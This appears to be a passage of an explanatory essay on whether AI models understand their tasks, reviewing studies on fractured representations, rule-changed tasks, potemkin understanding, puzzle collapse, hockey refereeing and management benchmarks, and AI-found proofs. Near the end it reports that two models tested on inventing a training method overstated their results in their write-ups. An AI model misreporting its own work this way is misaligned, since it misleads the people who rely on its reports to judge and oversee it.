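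These gaps limit negative conclusions more than positive ones. If changing a feature changes the answer as predicted, the feature matters, even if the autoencoder missed much else. But if researchers search for a feature for icing the puck and don't find one, the model may still have it in the part that the autoencoder left out.

### Two ways to draw a skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) raises the separate concern that a model may perform perfectly while its knowledge is badly organised. The paper compares two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes a point's coordinates and outputs its colour, so the picture shows the network's output for every possible input.

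People had bred the first network on a website called Picbreeder, where a visitor saw 15 pictures and chose which ones would be the parents of the next generation, without needing a particular image in mind. Kumar and colleagues then gave a second network the same layers, started it from random parameters and used gradient descent to copy the finished skull, and the copy looked identical.

The networks were very different inside. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers, and separate neurons corresponded to features such as the eyes and mouth. Changing one weight opened or closed the mouth, and changing another made the skull wink. The trained network showed no symmetry until its last layer, and changing any weight produced meaningless distortions in the picture. Kumar and colleagues call its representation fractured, because it stores one idea in several unconnected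 pieces, and entangled, because changing one thing also changes others that should be independent.

To test the objection that the disorder depends on the choice of coordinates, Kumar and colleagues examined the trained network in other coordinates and also changed many weights together in random directions. The disorder remained. A more serious objection is that a network doesn't need to learn that skulls are symmetrical to reproduce a single picture of one. Kumar and colleagues ask whether training on trillions of skulls would produce a unified representation, but they don't answer. That is the question that matters for language models, which are trained on many examples of most things.

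Kumar and colleagues have less evidence from language models. GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials, but got the same sum wrong every time with chickens, ducks and geese, which suggests that it lacked one general method for counting things. GPT-4 got such sums right, which Kumar and colleagues say could mean either that it had unified its methods or that it had more separate methods covering more cases. Correct answers fit both explanations, so researchers would have to edit the circuit that adds pencils and see whether the answers about chickens also changed.

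Later work has mostly developed the idea instead of disputing it. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) explains how two representations can match on all the training data but differ after an intervention. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) tries to prevent the problem by adding a term to the loss that rewards regular representations like those of the bred networks. In experiments on grokking, small transformers trained with both this term and weight decay generalised in less than a tenth of the training steps needed with weight decay alone. Without weight decay, the new term cut the number of steps to less than a hundredth.

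## Whether performance survives changes to the problem

A language model can answer ordinary questions about the NHL standings because it has learned how points work, or because it has learned what people usually write about them. If it has only learned what people write, it should fail when the rules change, just as the full-season formula failed once the season no longer had 82 games. Researchers have therefore tested models on altered versions of tasks the models do well.

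### Two ways to misread a score

In the early 1900s, a German horse called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with a hoof. A psychologist found that Hans was reacting to the people watching, who unknowingly relaxed slightly when he reached the right number. When nobody present knew the answer, he usually got it wrong. Melanie Mitchell uses the horse as a cautionary tale in the Quanta Magazine interview and recommends testing AI with methods adapted from those psychologists use on babies and animals.

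Someone can give a wrong answer without lacking the ability being tested. In 1965 Chomsky distinguished competence, what a speaker knows about a language, from performance, what the speaker does on a particular occasion. Tired people, for example, make grammatical slips in their own language. A network can also fail for reasons unrelated to the subject, such as a limit on the length of its answer or a video that is missing the crucial moment. A good test has to rule out such failures, as well as successes that don't depend on the ability being tested.

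### Familiar tasks with one rule changed

In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu, Qiu and colleagues wrote a task as a function f_w(x), where x is the particular problem and w is the set of conditions under which it must be solved. Ordinary tests use new values of x but keep w the same. The researchers changed w in 11 kinds of task while keeping the general method the same.

For example, researchers asked models to add two-digit numbers in base 9, which has no digit 9, so a column carries when it reaches nine. To add 27 and 46, we add 7 and 6 to get thirteen, which is one nine plus four. We write 4, carry 1, and get 74. A model that added in base 10 instead would answer 73.

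A model might also fail because it hadn't taken in the new rule. Wu and colleagues therefore added an easier question about each change, such as which number comes next in base 9. These are the results for GPT-4 when they told it to think step by step:

| Task and change | Usual rules | Changed rules | Easier question about the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition, in base 9 | 98.2% | 38.6% | 90.0% |
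| Judging whether a chess opening is legal, with knights and bishops swapped | 87.8% | 53.6% | 100% |
| Completing a set in the card game SET, with one rule reversed | 100% | 61.0% | 96.0% |

GPT-4 could say where the pieces started, but it judged the altered chess openings little better than guessing, which would get half the questions right.

GPT-4 also did better with rules that people use more often. Without thinking step by step, it got 82.3% of sums right in base 8, which programmers use, and 23.4% in base 9. The schoolbook method is about equally hard in both bases, so this is good evidence that GPT-4 relied partly on having seen similar sums.

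But the low scores understated what the model could do. After 16 worked examples, it got 88.4% of the base-9 sums right. Models that did better on the usual tasks also tended to do better on the changed ones, and Wu and colleagues concluded that reasoning and reciting lie on a continuum. People would also be slower in base 9, but Wu and colleagues hypothesise that people could still get the answers right with enough time, which is a claim about their competence.

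Researchers later had to make harder changes to the problems. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) has 23 kinds of task, including sorting words in an alphabet with two letters swapped and calculating with invented operations. The best general-purpose model averaged 23.9%, and the best model trained to reason at length averaged 54.2%. These scores are low partly because the researchers made each task harder until two reference models both scored below 70%. While doing this, they found that one model evaluated long logical expressions by treating them as a line of code, so lengthening the expressions didn't make them harder.

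*PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) tested eleven leading models on familiar puzzles with small changes. The models rarely adjusted their reasoning, and some produced polished arguments that fitted only the original puzzle. The sceptical position predicts such failures when an altered problem still looks familiar.

All of these models are now old. The models that proved new theorems in 2026 could probably do arithmetic in base 9, but their proofs don't show whether their answers would reflect a small change to a puzzle that was common in their training data.

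### Defining a concept and then misusing it

A short exam can test a person's understanding because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) formalize this assumption in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*. They represent an interpretation of a concept as a function f that gives 1 to examples valid under that interpretation and 0 to all others. The correct interpretation is f\*, and F_h is the set of interpretations that people might have. A set of questions S is a "keystone" if the only f in F_h that agrees with f\* on all of S is f\* itself.

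A model may interpret a concept in a way that no person would. If its interpretation agrees with f\* on S but differs elsewhere, the model passes the exam and still has the concept wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great. For instance, final NHL totals might be a fair exam for people, because few would think of 82 + W − L, but not for a network that could easily learn the formula.

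"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" reports a test in which seven models defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. The models then had to recognise examples of the concepts they had defined correctly, produce new examples, and edit existing ones. GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, then filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked whether the word rhymed, it answered that it didn't.

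The paper reports failure rates of 0.55 for recognising examples and 0.40 for each of the other tasks. The first figure is double the models' actual error rate of about 27.5%. Guessing would get half of the recognition questions right, so the researchers doubled the error rate to make guessing score 1. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, undoes the doubling throughout. The smaller figures are still high for models that had just given the right definitions.

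Mancoridis and colleagues also tested whether models were consistent. Each model produced an example or a non-example of a concept and later had to classify it as one or the other. With the paper's doubling of the rates undone, GPT-4o contradicted itself 32% of the time, while o3-mini, which reasons before answering, did so less than 2% of the time. Some of o3-mini's concepts may still have been partly wrong, but it applied them much more consistently than GPT-4o on this test.

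In another test, models wrote and answered their own questions, then graded the answers. One question was about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers. Claude correctly answered that they were third cousins, then marked that answer wrong. The models graded wrongly about 31% of the time. The paper treats this as a lower bound on misunderstanding, since a model can also accept its own wrong answers. But a grader who understands a concept can still make a careless mistake.

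The weakest part of the argument is its claim about people, because students often learn a definition before they can apply it. Mancoridis and colleagues anticipate this objection and found that models which had also classified several examples correctly did only modestly better on further ones. However, they support their claim that the tasks weren't too hard for people with examples of the models' mistakes rather than people's scores. Language models process pieces of words rather than sounds, which may explain some of the literary failures, such as those involving rhyme, but wouldn't explain the mistakes in game theory. If those mistakes reflect missing knowledge of how to use a concept, they fit Freeborn's idea of fractured understanding.

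*Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) tested newer models on false definitions of software terms. GPT-5.2 detected about 96% of them, whether or not it reasoned first. Its explanations were almost always right when it reasoned, but when it didn't, some of its correct verdicts were based on mistakes. Other models also reached correct verdicts from faulty assumptions. The test doesn't measure how well a model uses the terms, which is where the older models failed.

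### Why long puzzles defeat models

In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves: 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. Adding disks makes the solution longer but doesn't change the method.

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple used this and three other puzzles to test models that reason at length before answering. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect with five disks, but the models began to fail at seven or eight, and with more disks their accuracy fell to near zero. Near that point their reasoning also got shorter, though they had room to write more. Giving them the algorithm didn't help.

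Critics objected that some of the puzzles were impossible. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three. Long Tower of Hanoi solutions might also exceed the 64,000 tokens allowed for an answer. If each move takes about ten tokens, twelve disks need about 41,000 tokens and thirteen need about 82,000. The revised paper leaves out the larger river crossings and towers of more than twelve disks.

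These corrections don't remove the collapse, which starts with much smaller towers. But we would also expect a sharp collapse from a model that knows the method and occasionally makes a mistake. If each move has the same chance q of being right, the chance of a perfect solution for a tower with n disks is q^(2ⁿ − 1).

| Chance that each move is right | 5 disks | 8 disks | 10 disks |
|---|---|---|---|
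| 99% | 73% | 8% | 0.003% |
| 99.9% | 97% | 77% | 36% |

Shojaee and colleagues reply that the first mistake usually comes early, around move 40 with eight disks and within the first 100 moves with ten. This shows that the models weren't running out of space, but they could still have been making occasional slips. With an error rate of 1% per move, the first mistake comes at about move 100 on average, however long the solution. Shojaee and colleagues also made DeepSeek-R1 always choose its most probable next token, and its accuracy still collapsed. This removes randomness as a source of mistakes, but the model can still go wrong when the most probable token is incorrect.

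If the difficulty lies in carrying out the steps, it also makes sense that the algorithm didn't help, because the models may have known it already. Their failure is still relevant to understanding, because on Ryle's account an intelligent performer notices and corrects mistakes.

Failures on River Crossing are harder to explain by slips alone. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make about 100 correct moves in a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi, but it failed after about four trips in the three-pair crossing, which takes only 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the web contains fewer solved examples of that puzzle. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reran both puzzles. Models still struggled at around eight disks, even when they could work in smaller stages, but they completed solvable river crossings with more than 100 pairs. Crossings that large can be easier than they sound, because if the boat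 holds four, one pair can ferry the others across one pair at a time.

A model that can run code can solve the Tower of Hanoi with a few lines. The Apple team excluded code because standard programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data, and compared running it to a student using software in an integration exam. Excluding code is reasonable if the test is of the model alone, but measuring what the model can do with its usual tools would need a different test. The long proofs of 2026 passed checkers that reject any proof with a wrong step, so a few hundred steps are not a fixed limit for models that can check their work.

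### Calling penalties from video

In *RefereeBench*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested models on 925 clips from 11 sports, including ice hockey. About 30 certified referees labelled the clips and wrote most of the seven multiple-choice questions about each. The questions cover whether there was a foul, what kind it was, which penalty it deserved, the reasons for both, who was involved and when it happened. The best model, ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.8, got 61.1% right, followed by Gemini 3 Flash with 60.6%.

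Gemini did much better on hockey than on most of the other sports. The table compares its scores on four of the questions, with and without rulebook passages supplied by a search system. Guessing would score 25%.

| Question | All 11 sports | Ice hockey | Ice hockey, with rules supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which foul? | 57.2% | 78.8% | 74.7% |
| Why was it a foul? | 50.5% | 63.6% | 60.6% |
| Which penalty? | 60.3% | 90.9% | 94.9% |
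| Why that penalty? | 55.6% | 74.7% | 75.8% |

The score of 90.9% is less impressive than it looks, because most hockey penalties are minors and a model could do well by usually answering "minor". Gemini was much worse at identifying why the play was a foul.

Gemini also called too many fouls. Xu and colleagues collected 20 clips of normal play from each sport, and Gemini reported a foul in 37.7% of them. When they asked which foul had occurred, with "no foul" among the options, it chose a foul 63.6% of the time. A leading question raised this to 76.8%. A tendency to call fouls can raise scores on the main test, because its clips were selected for containing incidents for a referee to rule on. This may partly explain Doubao's score of 92.5% on whether there was a foul.

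Some of the models' errors come from misperceiving what happened rather than misapplying the rules. Gemini identified the players involved 79.2% of the time but the moment of the incident only 46.8% of the time. It received one still image per second, and a trip can take less than a second. It also sometimes reported events that did not happen, such as a referee's signal after a legal body check.

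Its knowledge of the rules was also incomplete. It scored 69.3% on 2,684 written questions from referee exams, 270 of them about ice hockey. Supplying rules with the clips lowered its average across the sports from 55.9% to 53.9%. Xu and colleagues explain that the right rule can't help a model that has misread the play, and that rule text may lead it to find an offence when the play is unclear.

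To separate the two causes, a referee could write a neutral description of each clip, including the position of every stick and skate but not the verdict. A model that failed only on the video would have a problem with seeing, while one that also failed on the description would have a problem with the rule. The exam questions concern different situations from the clips, so they can't replace the descriptions.

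Adding sound raised Gemini's overall score from 60.6% to 76.5%. The sounds of skates and sticks are informative, but so are whistles and commentary. The researchers had found the incidents by searching the commentary for words such as "foul" and "penalty". A model that hears the commentator say "tripping" may be taking its answer from that word instead of judging the play.

### Managing a hockey team

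*GM League Arena* (Zhou, Pan and Zhang, 2026) tested newer models as general managers in simulated leagues. In the hockey league, 31 models and one scripted program each ran a team for five seasons. Each drafted, traded and signed players, and had to stay solvent. The players' ratings came from real data.

Claude Opus 5.5 had the best results, with an average Elo rating of 1855, followed by GPT-6.1 Sol with 1824. (Elo ratings measure strength from results against other teams.) The scripted manager, which follows fixed rules about players' ability, age, potential, contracts and injuries, came 11th with 1573. It did better than 21 of the models, although it finished with a small debt. The gap between Opus and the script corresponds to Opus winning about 84% of games between them.

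The leading models clearly managed better than a sensible set of fixed rules. This is weak evidence that they understood hockey, because the simulator played the games and the models received numerical ratings. The six best models in the basketball league also finished in the top seven in hockey, baseball and American football, which suggests a general skill at managing budgets and trades. The ranking of any one model is uncertain, because Zhou and colleagues report a single five-season run for each sport, and GPT-6 Luna came tenth in baseball but 22nd in hockey.

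### Changing one hockey rule

One could test hockey understanding without video or player ratings by changing one rule and asking what sensible teams would do. For example, suppose a league follows NHL rules, except that a team that loses in regulation by exactly one goal gets one point.

A team trailing by a goal with two minutes left would normally pull its goalie. Suppose that doing so gives it a 15% chance of tying the game and a 35% chance of conceding, compared with 8% and 5% if it keeps him. We ignore the chance of more than one goal, and value a tie at 1.5 points, because a team that reaches overtime has one point and about an even chance of another. The expected points are:

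| Trailing by one | Pull the goalie | Keep the goalie |
|---|---|---|
| NHL rule | 1.5 × 0.15 = 0.225 | 1.5 × 0.08 = 0.12 |
| New rule | 0.225 + 0.50 = 0.725 | 0.12 + 0.87 = 0.99 |

Under the new rule the team should keep its goalie, since it would now lose a point if it conceded an empty-net goal. But a team trailing by two has more reason to pull him than before, because a single goal would earn a point and losing by three is no worse than losing by two. A tied team has less reason to play safe in the last minutes, because it would still get a point if it conceded once. A model that merely associated the new rule with caution would get the last two cases wrong.

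The tester should first ask how many points a team gets for losing 3-2 in regulation, to check that the model has taken in the rule. The tester should also decide on the right answers in advance and use many invented rules, including some that change only a name. Experienced coaches should take the same test. Rugby union already gives a bonus point for a narrow defeat, so a model might draw on what people have written about rugby, but applying that correctly to goalies would still be impressive.

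### Proofs that nobody had written

The strongest evidence against the view that models only repeat familiar patterns comes from mathematics. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). In November OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the fastest way to multiply two large n-by-n tables of numbers takes about n^2.25 operations (Andreas Maier, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, 2026). Many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2, so the model can't have reached 9/4 by repeating the prevailing opinion.

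These results remove one of the main worries about test scores. A model can't copy a proof that doesn't exist, and confident wording or superficial cues don't affect a proof checker's result.

The agents did a great deal of searching. Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours is equivalent to one agent working for about 100 years, and the published proof leaves out everything that didn't work. But search alone couldn't have been enough, because a proof with 100 steps and ten plausible choices at each has 10^100 possible sequences. The agents must have been good at judging which ideas were promising. Dennett similarly told Block that intelligent conversation must avoid an exponential explosion of search.

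Other results may have needed less searching. In November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song solved a decades-old problem about finding the cheapest way to connect a network. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that they wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI". The three researchers checked, simplified and clarified the result.

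The models also built on earlier human work, and people disagree about how much. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up its Navier–Stokes method after hearing about his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026), a committee of outside experts accepted another of the company's proofs but said it did not properly credit the human work behind it. This reliance on earlier work makes it harder to tell which ideas came from the models, but it doesn't show that they lacked understanding, because mathematicians build on earlier work too.

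If understanding is a kind of ability, the proofs are strong evidence that these systems understand parts of mathematics. In the Navier–Stokes case, the ability belongs to thousands of agents and a checker working together, and one model alone might have much less of it. The evidence also concerns equations, so we can infer little from it about whether the same model could recognise a trip or advise a coach.

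### Inventing a training method

The research group Epoch AI tested models on a problem with no proof checker. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), it asked them to invent a training method for AI models that worked as well as a recent human-designed one they hadn't seen. The models could run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated the results.

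One explanation is that experiments give slower and less certain feedback than a proof checker, which can reject a bad step immediately. An agent can try thousands of proofs cheaply, but thousands of dollars pay for only a limited number of training runs. The agent then has to decide what to try next from a few noisy results, which it must also report honestly as part of the task.

Epoch AI also tested two newer models that already knew about the human method. They did better but still didn't fully solve the task, so recalling the method wasn't enough to make it work. The study covers only one method and four models, and the failure may have more to do with running experiments than with understanding how training works. Still, the study shows that success at proving theorems doesn't guarantee success at research where nobody can check each step.
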